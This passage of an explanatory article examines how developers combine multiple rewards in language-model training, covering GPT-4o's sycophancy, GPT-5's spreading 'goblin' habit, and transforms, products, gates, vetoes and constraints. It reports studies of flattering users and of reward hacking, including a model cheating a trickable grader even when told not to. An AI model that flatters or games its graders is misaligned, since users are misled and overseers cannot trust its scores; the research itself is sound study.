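A difference in scale could have had the same effect if scores from the thumbs data varied more than those from the primary reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company may have chosen too large a weight, or it may have applied a reasonable weight to a reward with a wide range. Retraining with the new reward rescaled to match the primary reward's spread would help distinguish between these explanations.

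The evidence that the added reward was faulty is better, because research on other preference data has found the same bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people chose the more agreeable of two responses, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one. Among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the difference was 8.6 percentage points overall and 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. For such claims, it was 3.4 points among crowdworkers hired by Anthropic and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to represent diverse values. Arena visitors probably resemble ChatGPT's users most closely, although they compared pairs of responses instead of giving thumbs ratings.

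Training on a single reward can also produce sycophancy. The same team trained a small Llama model using only scores from a language-model judge, which followed a rubric for one value, such as supportiveness or social harmony. The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but one rubric rewarded the model for not correcting users even when they were wrong.

For each of 20 values, the team trained some models with a rubric that emphasised the value and others with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3.0 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, but values picked at random had effects in both directions.

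Adding the rewards together probably didn't create GPT-4o's flattery, since training on thumbs ratings alone would presumably have produced even more of it. The sum determined how much of the flattery reached users, and it allowed a new reward term to undo behaviour that an older term had maintained.

Rewards also don't explain all of the flattery. OpenAI restored a version from March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain flattery in March. It is unclear whether it was new, because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, describes thumbs ratings as an established part of how the company teaches its models. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI employee who blamed the system prompt for some of the behaviour.

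Memory may have contributed too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user before the question, without any further training. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

Meta has been more cautious with such ratings. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but found the data noisy even after extensive filtering. They used only two of the predictions, thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, and only to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. They call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

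### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this alarming, but the words became even more common with GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

Most of the mentions came from one setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response:

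$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

OpenAI then compared responses that used the creature words with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with the words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The company had meant to reward playfulness but had unknowingly also rewarded the creature words, a by-product of that playfulness.

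This explains the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI had applied the style reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt as in responses with it.

Adding rewards within a response can't explain that spread, because responses outside the Nerdy condition had no style reward in their total. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict it either. It applies to each prompt separately, and the system prompt is part of the prompt, so the style reward affects the optimum only for prompts where that reward is present. With perfect optimisation, the extra goblins would have stayed in Nerdy responses, so their spread shows that the policy failed to match its target, in Korbak and colleagues' terms.

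None of the three failures defined earlier clearly fits this incident. OpenAI hasn't reported that another objective declined, as neglect would require. A verbal habit is a loss of variety, but a much smaller one than mode collapse. The incident shows that developers can't isolate rewards just by applying them to different prompts. DeepSeek and NVIDIA give each kind of prompt its own reward, but this doesn't prevent a reward for one kind from changing responses to another.

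### How the habit spread

The habit spread through the network's shared parameters. A language model gives each possible next word a score and uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score of "goblin" by $\delta$ in every context, it multiplies the word's odds by $e^\delta$. A rare word's probability then grows by almost the same proportion with or without the Nerdy prompt, which is the pattern OpenAI saw. Raising the score by about 1 is enough for a 175% rise. OpenAI hasn't identified the mechanism, so this is only the simplest change that would fit.

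A KL penalty would do little to prevent such a change. If goblins appeared in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary responses before training and 2.75 of every 1,000 afterwards, and nothing else changed, the divergence would be about 0.001. With the $\beta$ of 0.001 that DeepSeek used, the penalty would be about a millionth of a point.

Experiments on other models show that training one behaviour often changes others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened one trait at a time in three models and measured 23 others. The other traits shifted on average about a quarter as much as the intended one, including when the models were trained using GRPO with a single reward. Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that even training a model on a judge's scores for lists of invented syllables or numbers can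 shift the model's preferences slightly towards the judge's favourite animal.

OpenAI's case prompted a more direct test. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach two small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then measured how often the models mentioned them under other prompts. The table shows the results when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Some runs added a penalty for any change in how the model responded without a system prompt.

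| Model | Extra penalty | Mentions under training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The habit spread much less when the training prompt described a distinctive character. After training with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others, even without the penalty. The Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, so the wide spread OpenAI saw needs further explanation.

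Reinforcement learning may be part of it. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on programming problems with a grader that it could trick. The model cheated in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

Reusing model responses as training data is another likely cause. Developers often select responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of those responses mention goblins, fine-tuning teaches the habit directly, even where no style reward applies. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

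Training a model on one habit can also make a later, unrelated habit spread further to other system prompts. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins, using no system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under a specific system prompt. The goblin training reduced the gap in sycophancy between that prompt and the others from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless clearly relevant.

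The extra penalty in Zhao and colleagues' experiments might let a developer keep a style reward while limiting how far the style spreads, but they haven't shown this for reinforcement learning. In the programming experiment, the penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the training prompt, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. That result is ideal for cheating, which a developer doesn't want under any prompt, but if the developer wants a playful style under one prompt, the same penalty might suppress it there too.

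## Transforms, products, gates and minimums

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one objective can offset any failure on another. Other rules for combining scores limit this. In the earlier example of a risky request, full compliance scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 10, and a careful partial answer scores 4 on both. If each objective must score at least 3, only the partial answer is acceptable, although no choice of weights would make it win under a weighted sum.

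### Adding log-probabilities

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what the trained policy should produce. They want it to write what the reference policy would write, given that the response is good. If $G$ is the event that a labeller judges the response good, Bayes' rule gives the target

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(G \mid y)^{1/\beta},$$

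where $\beta = 1$ is exact conditioning and a smaller $\beta$ favours good responses more strongly. The optimal policy for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$, so the two match if $u(y) = \log P(G \mid y)$.

They call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that probability is $\sigma(r(y) - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference response's score. With several objectives, a response should be good on all of them. If a labeller's judgements on the different objectives are independent of one another for a given prompt and response, the probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

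$$u(y) = \log \prod_i \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The developer still sums the terms, but each is now a log-probability and can't exceed zero. One more point of raw score adds almost one point to the total when the score is far below the reference level, and almost nothing when it is far above. Raising a score from the reference level to infinity adds only $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

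With a reference level of 3 on both objectives, the three responses come out as follows.

| Response | Helpfulness term | Harmlessness term | Total | Probability of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | −0.001 | −3.05 | −3.05 | 5% |
| Careful partial answer | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.63 | 53% |
| Refusal | −3.05 | −0.001 | −3.05 | 5% |

If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy chooses the partial answer 85% of the time. If we add the raw scores instead, it chooses that answer 6% of the time.

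In a closer comparison from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both objectives, and another does so 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The two responses' raw scores have equal sums, so training on those sums wouldn't favour either response. Training on the transformed scores with $\beta = 1$ raises the odds of the balanced response over the other by a factor of 1.8.

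The weak point is the assumption that labellers' judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. The assumption applies to judgements of a single response, so it still allows helpful responses to be harmless more or less often than others. But judgements of a single response can also be linked. Suppose half the labellers assume that a question about dosing comes from a nurse, and find a detailed answer both helpful and harmless. The other half assume the user is at risk and find it neither. The answer is then good on both counts for 50% of labellers, but the formula gives 25%. If instead half find the answer helpful but harmful, and the other half find it harmless but unhelpful, the true figure is 0%, and the formula still gives 25%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate rewards can't reveal such links.

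Overlapping objectives cause a similar error. If two reward models both measure politeness, the formula squares the probability that a response is polite, so it penalizes the policy twice for the same fault.

### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on Anthropic's preference data, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, using the best results from nine weightings.

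The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum at every KL distance from the original model. Wang and colleagues credit the logical AND for its advantage close to the original model, where a policy has little room to exploit errors in the rewards. Further away, the raw sum got worse with more optimisation, and the gap widened. The researchers found that training on the sum of raw rewards led to more severe reward hacking than training on helpfulness alone. The policy pushed its harmlessness scores very high, then exploited the helpfulness model harder to make up for the helpfulness score it had lost.

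The transformed sum also won in a test that involved no training and only kept the best of up to 191 sampled responses, so its advantage doesn't depend on the training algorithm. However, a response counts as a success only if it does well on every objective, which suits the transformed rule. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the two small ones.

The method depends heavily on the reference level. The next table applies different levels to the three responses, again with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$.

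| Reference level on both objectives | Probability of the partial answer |
|---|---|
| −5 | 33% |
| 0 | 49% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 8 | 35% |
| 10 | 12% |

If the level is too low, every response is almost certain to count as good, so training hardly distinguishes between them. If it is too high, every score falls on the nearly straight part of the curve, so the rule turns back into a plain sum.

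The reference level also has to suit each prompt, because the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores no longer cancels after a nonlinear transform. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, helpfulness training did worse than with no transform. For helpfulness, they instead sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained a small model to predict a chosen percentile of the scores. They used the 85th percentile when training on helpfulness alone and the 75th when training on both objectives. For harmlessness alone, they used the score of a stock refusal.

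The reference levels replace the weights in setting the balance between objectives. Lowering the level for one objective makes its term saturate earlier, and training then shifts to the other. A developer who switches to the transform also has to retune the KL coefficient $\beta$, because the transformed runs needed a much smaller value to move equally far from the original model.

### Utility-inspired transforms

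Maura-Rivero and colleagues borrow their curve from economics, where utility functions often give each extra unit of a good less value than the one before. With the settings they chose, a reward $r$ with threshold $\tau$ becomes

$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \log(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau, \\ b\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

The factor $b$, which they set to 2, controls the penalty for falling short. With a threshold of 3 on both objectives, full compliance and refusal each total $\log 8 - 6 = -3.9$, and the partial answer totals $2\log 2 = 1.4$. Unlike the log-sigmoid, this curve never levels off completely, but it flattens so much that a response would need a score of about 405 on one objective to cancel a zero on the other.

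They trained a Gemma model with two billion parameters on the same Anthropic data, and a larger Gemma model compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transform won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness ones. Counting each tie as half a win reduces the harmlessness figure to 61%, which implies that more than half of all the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

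In that experiment, only the harmlessness reward was transformed, so the helpfulness reward can still grow without limit. In the example, with the threshold at 3, full compliance then totals $10 - 6 = 4$ and the partial answer totals $4 + 0.69 = 4.69$. If full compliance scored 11 on helpfulness instead of 10, its total would be 5, again the higher of the two.

The extra penalty mattered more than the flattening. Removing the flattening made the model slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful, while removing the extra penalty made it much less helpful because it kept evading questions. The second result is surprising because a weaker penalty for harm should make evasion less attractive. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain it.

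### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product of rewards to train GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a replacement that judges the response instead. One reward model scores helpfulness $h$ and another scores safety $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

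$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, full compliance with the policy gets 1, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. If we divide the example's scores by 10 and multiply them, fully complying with the request and refusing it both earn 0, and the partial answer earns $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$.

In a product, only a score of zero works as a veto. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets 0.5 overall and beats a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.4, so helpfulness can still make up for a borderline violation.

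The result also depends on where each scale puts zero. If a developer adds $c$ to every score in the example, full compliance and refusal each earn $(10 + c)\,c$, and the partial answer earns $(4 + c)^2$. The partial answer wins only if $c$ is below 8. Negative scores are worse, because two failures of −3 multiply to +9. Raw Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero, so they are unsuitable for multiplying. OpenAI's safety score avoids the problem because the policy defines what counts as zero.

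If every refusal scored zero on helpfulness, the policy couldn't get any reward for a request that it can't safely fulfil. OpenAI's helpfulness model therefore also rewards indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. An informative refusal might then score 0.5 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, and beat the partial answer's 0.16.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary of the same work, shows the intended effect with a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite fireworks from a distance. The older model, o3, calculated everything, while GPT-5 withheld the figures and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

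Yuan and colleagues trained one model with refusal training and another with safe completions, keeping the architecture, pretraining data and other training the same. Human reviewers then compared the models' responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | 87% | 90% |
| Response is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |

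The share of responses rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. An automated grader, run on about 9,000 prompts across several safety topics, found better safety where the user's intent was unclear and similar safety elsewhere. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and concrete safe alternatives a 3. The human reviewers weren't using that scale, so their preference is stronger evidence.

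The comparison supports the whole training method but can't isolate the product, because several things changed together:

- The supervised stage taught three kinds of response (a direct answer, a safe high-level answer, and a refusal with alternatives) instead of two.
- The reward penalised unsafe content according to its severity, where refusal training had rewarded correct refusals.
- The helpfulness reward included indirect help.

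OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, changing the test from whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would make wrongdoing materially easier. Training a third model on $h + s$, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the multiplication contributes.

A product shrinks quickly as objectives are added. Five scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.33. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules on several properties at once, instead uses the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores. The geometric mean ranks responses in the same order as the product and returns 0.8 for these five scores, but a single zero still reduces it to zero.

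### Gates and conditioned rewards

A gate pays one reward only if another has reached a threshold. To make reward $r_k$ depend on $r_l$ in this way, a developer multiplies it by a switch $g$,

$$\tilde r_k = g\,r_k,$$

where $g$ is 1 when $r_l$ reaches the threshold $t$ and 0 when it falls short.

Whether the gate applies to one objective or both can change which answer scores highest. Suppose the developer counts helpfulness only if harmlessness is at least 3, but always counts harmlessness. Full compliance then totals 0, the partial answer 8 and the refusal 10. If harmlessness also counts only when helpfulness is at least 3, the refusal drops to 0 and the partial answer scores highest. A one-way gate therefore suits objectives with a clear order of priority, such as correctness before brevity. Two objectives that each have a minimum need gates in both directions.

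Liu and colleagues tested a one-way gate on the mathematics task in which their seven-billion-parameter model had met the length limit but lost accuracy in doing so. They gave the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens only when the answer was correct. The last two columns are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Length reward paid for | AIME accuracy | AIME answers too long | Accuracy, five tests | Too long, five tests |
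|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | All answers | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | Correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO | All answers | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

The gate raised AIME accuracy above the original model's when used with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. With GRPO, it made answers longer without raising average accuracy.

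Moderate cuts in the weight on length had little effect without the gate, but with it, reducing that weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily allowed more long answers.

The ranking of answers can't explain this difference. At a length weight of 0.75, a long correct answer already outscores a short wrong one by 1 to 0.75. The likelier explanation is what happens when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. The totals then differ only in length, and GRPO divides by their spread, so a weight of 0.25 produces exactly the same advantages as a weight of 1. With the gate, all the wrong answers earn zero and the group causes no update. (GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so the explanation fits it less well.)

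*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives theoretical support for treating rewards unequally. In a simplified model with two pass-or-fail rewards, a rule that treats both alike and gives credit for passing either one drives GRPO towards the easier reward, wherever training starts. Anchoring the total to the primary reward reverses this and still gives credit for passing both. The proof covers only two rewards, and the method needs one objective that clearly deserves priority. It isn't obvious that either helpfulness or harmlessness deserves priority over the other.

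### No signal below the threshold

A gate that rewards only responses that pass every check gives all failing responses the same zero reward, however many checks they fail. In the earlier example of five independent checks, only one response in 32 passes them all. The chance that no response in a group of 16 earns a reward is therefore $(31/32)^{16}$, or 60%, and such a group provides no training signal. A plain sum would still give a response that passes four checks a higher reward than one that passes two.

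Verma softened the gate in the search-agent project. If $F$ is the answer's overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, the reward became

$$F + F\,\sigma(F) \times (\text{side rewards}).$$

The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The smooth form is useful because a partly correct answer still earns part of the side rewards. Verma justifies it partly by saying it keeps the reward differentiable, but reinforcement learning never differentiates the reward. In the project's comparison runs, training without the gate did not collapse, but its results declined. A gate with constant strength did worst among the changes to the reward's structure.

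Verma warns that the method fails if almost every answer has zero overlap, because the gate then stays shut. The remedies are teaching the model with examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

Three of the side terms were penalties, and multiplying a penalty by zero removes it, so a wrong answer after a hundred pointless searches is penalized no more than a wrong answer after one. A developer may want to gate only the positive side rewards and apply the penalties to every answer.

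In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) also object that gates discard useful distinctions among failed responses. They instead compute separate advantages for the primary and secondary objectives, then combine the two asymmetrically to protect the primary objective's preference. In their experiments, this method gave the best results on the primary objective and was best or competitive on the secondary one.

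### Vetoes in rubrics

Many developers now score open-ended responses with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language-model judge checks one by one. Adding up the scores has the usual problem that many small merits can outweigh one serious fault. Several papers from 2026 add vetoes to prevent this.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels some criteria essential and scores each criterion from 0 to 1. It sets the weighted sum to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1. A separate check sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages.

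*CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by pass-or-fail checks aimed at reward hacking, so failing any check removes the whole reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a veto when scoring answers to questions about images. If the judge confirms that a response has fallen into a listed pitfall, the response loses credit for both the final answer and the rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts the veto in the judge's instructions. It groups the criteria into dimensions, and the judge gives credit for a dimension only if the response meets every criterion in it and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. Extra material cannot restore lost credit. The dimension scores are still summed, so a good result on one can offset a failure on another. Grouping 20 criteria into four dimensions, for example, leaves four items that can offset one another instead of 20.

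Vetoes magnify the judge's mistakes. If each of five checks wrongly fails a good response 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, 23% of perfect responses score zero. With 20 checks, 64% do. In a weighted sum, each false alarm would lower the score only by that criterion's weight. The judge can also miss violations. *CARE* aims to make hacking unrewarding, but a hack that the judge misses one time in ten is still rewarded one time in ten, and training can then reinforce whatever made the judge miss it. Vetoes are therefore safest for a few serious faults that are easy to recognise.

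### Maximising the lowest score

The max-min rule rewards a response only for its lowest score, so full compliance and refusal get 0 and the partial answer gets 4. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the partial answer 96% of the time. When every reward is pass or fail, the minimum equals the product, so it also lacks signal when most responses fail at least one.

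Several methods for language models take the minimum of *average* rewards, however, and the result can be very different. *MPO* (2025) describes one of them, MaxMin-RLHF, which uses a separate reward model for each set of preferences and trains the policy to raise the lowest reward. *Projection Optimization* (2025) writes the objective as

$$\max_\pi \Big[\min_i \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

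Without the penalty, the earlier coin flip between full compliance and refusal beats the partial answer, although every response it produces is unacceptable.

Even with the penalty, maximizing the lowest average doesn't make each response meet several requirements. The lowest average equals the weighted average under the least favourable weights, so training is a game between the policy and an opponent who picks the weights. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter. The best policy is therefore also the best policy for some fixed weighted sum. In the example, those weights are both one half, and at $\beta = 1$ the partial answer gets 15.5%, the same as under that sum. Taking the minimum of averages is reasonable if each reward measures how well the policy serves one group of users overall.

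*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar game while the model writes. Before each block of text, its method estimates the average reward on every objective for possible continuations of the response, and chooses continuations that do well under the least favourable weights. Because these averages are for one partly written response, the weights can shift if that response starts to become harmful. This brings the rule closer to judging responses one at a time.

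### Between the sum and the minimum

*Projection Optimization* treats max-min as one end of a family of rules with a parameter $p$. The power mean shows how such a family works. For two scores with equal weight, it is

$$M_p = \Big(\frac{r_1^p + r_2^p}{2}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean is the plain average at $p = 1$, and it approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $p$ approaches $-\infty$. The partial answer has a power mean of 4 for every $p$. Each extreme falls from 5 at $p = 1$ to 2.5 at $p = 0.5$, and to 0 once $p$ reaches 0. The partial answer scores higher than either extreme for any $p$ below about 0.76, so a modest departure from the sum is enough to favor it here.

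Tchebycheff rules measure each objective's shortfall from an ideal score and minimise the largest weighted shortfall. They can find Pareto-optimal solutions that some other rules miss in the non-convex parts of a front (*SURFACE*, 2026). With an ideal score of 11 and weights of one half, the largest weighted shortfall is 5.5 for each extreme and 3.5 for the partial answer, so the rule chooses the partial answer.

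The largest shortfall depends on only one objective at a time, so a smooth version is often easier to train on. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1, sets an ideal value $z_i$ slightly above 1, and maximises

$$S = -\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - r_i)}{\mu}\Big).$$

Only the largest shortfall counts as $\mu$ approaches zero, but the ranking gets closer to the weighted sum's as $\mu$ grows. With weights of one half and the example's scores divided by 10, the partial answer wins if $\mu$ is below about 0.6. The method rescales each reward using the lowest and highest values seen so far, so one extreme score can change an objective's scale for the rest of training.

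*RVPO* (2026) uses the same kind of exponential formula to penalise unequal scores. For $n$ rewards, a soft minimum with strength $k$ is approximately the average minus a penalty for variance:

$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k r_i}\Big) \approx \bar r - \frac{k}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(r),$$

if $k$ is small. Here the variance is between the scores of a single response. It is 25 for each extreme and 0 for the partial answer, so the partial answer overtakes them once $k$ exceeds about 0.08.

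In Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine methods on competition mathematics, smooth Tchebycheff finished with an accuracy of 0.44 on the base version of the small Qwen2.5 model. Their own controller, COVER, reached 0.42, but the Tchebycheff run's responses were three to four times as long. The Tchebycheff run's accuracy still fell by at least 0.10 from its peak, so the rule didn't prevent neglect. On the small Qwen3 model, where the plain sum caused interference, the Tchebycheff rule improved all three objectives.

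### When one objective takes over

Training a model to raise its lowest score can mean ignoring the others. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) trained a model on several reasoning tasks and adjusted their weights to favour the worst one. The weight on that task quickly approached 1 while the others fell almost to zero. If the model can't yet learn the worst task, most of the training effort is wasted.

The same work found that GRPO's training objective is a poor guide to which task the model does worst on. The objective can be zero whether every sampled answer is wrong or every one is right, because in both cases no answer has an advantage over the others. A developer has to track the average rewards instead.

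Noise also affects which objective sets the minimum. Suppose a response truly deserves the same score on five objectives. Four reward models have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the fifth has errors with a standard deviation of 3. The fifth will give the lowest score about 43% of the time, instead of the 20% expected if all five were equally accurate, and its errors will account for most of the variation in the minimum. Training then mainly teaches the policy to avoid responses that the least reliable model scores low.

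The minimum does offer some protection against errors in the other direction. If one reward model scores a response far too high, a sum rises by the full error, but the minimum rises only if that model's score would otherwise have been the lowest, and then only as far as the next lowest. This protection requires scores on a common scale. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score would leave the ranking under a plain sum unchanged, but the harmlessness score would then rarely be the minimum. In the example, full compliance would have a minimum of 5, above the partial answer's unchanged 4.

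## Constraints: setting weights by a required level

A developer who can't say how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth may still know how harmless the model has to be. Constrained training starts from that requirement. It maximises one objective while keeping the average of another at or above a required level $\tau$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] \ge \tau.$$

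The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the constraint with an adjustable charge for missing it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] - \tau\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier. At any given moment, $-\lambda\tau$ is the same for every policy, so training maximises the ordinary weighted sum $r_1 + \lambda r_2$. The difference is that the weight moves. The algorithm regularly measures the average of $r_2$ and updates

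$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\tau - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2])\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The weight rises while the average is too low and falls once the average exceeds the required level. With several objectives, a developer can mix the two approaches. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives some objectives fixed weights and each of the others a multiplier, then adds everything together.

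### Three updates

In the earlier example of a risky request, the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are (10, 0) for full compliance, (0, 10) for a refusal and (4, 4) for a careful partial answer. Suppose the developer maximises helpfulness and requires an average harmlessness of 3. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, $\beta$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that training reaches the optimal policy for the current weight before each update.

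| Update | λ before | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Distance from 3 | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.8 | 0.14 | 2.86 below | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 8.7 | 1.20 | 1.80 below | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 5.7 | 4.16 | 1.16 above | 0.85 |

Further updates move the weight above and below 0.91 by smaller and smaller amounts. At 0.91, average harmlessness is exactly 3, as required, but the policy complies fully 66% of the time, refuses 27% of the time and gives the partial answer only 6% of the time. The constrained solution is also the optimum of a weighted sum, so it misses the same compromise as every other weighted sum.

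If every response had to have a harmlessness of at least 3, the constraint would rule out full compliance, as a per-response gate does. The partial answer would then have a probability of 98%.

### Safe RLHF and seven fixed weights

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Labellers marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

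The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data. The cost model learned to predict which of two responses was more harmful. Its loss also pushed the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below zero. An ordinary preference score has no meaningful zero, but here zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, so the team could state a required level in absolute terms.

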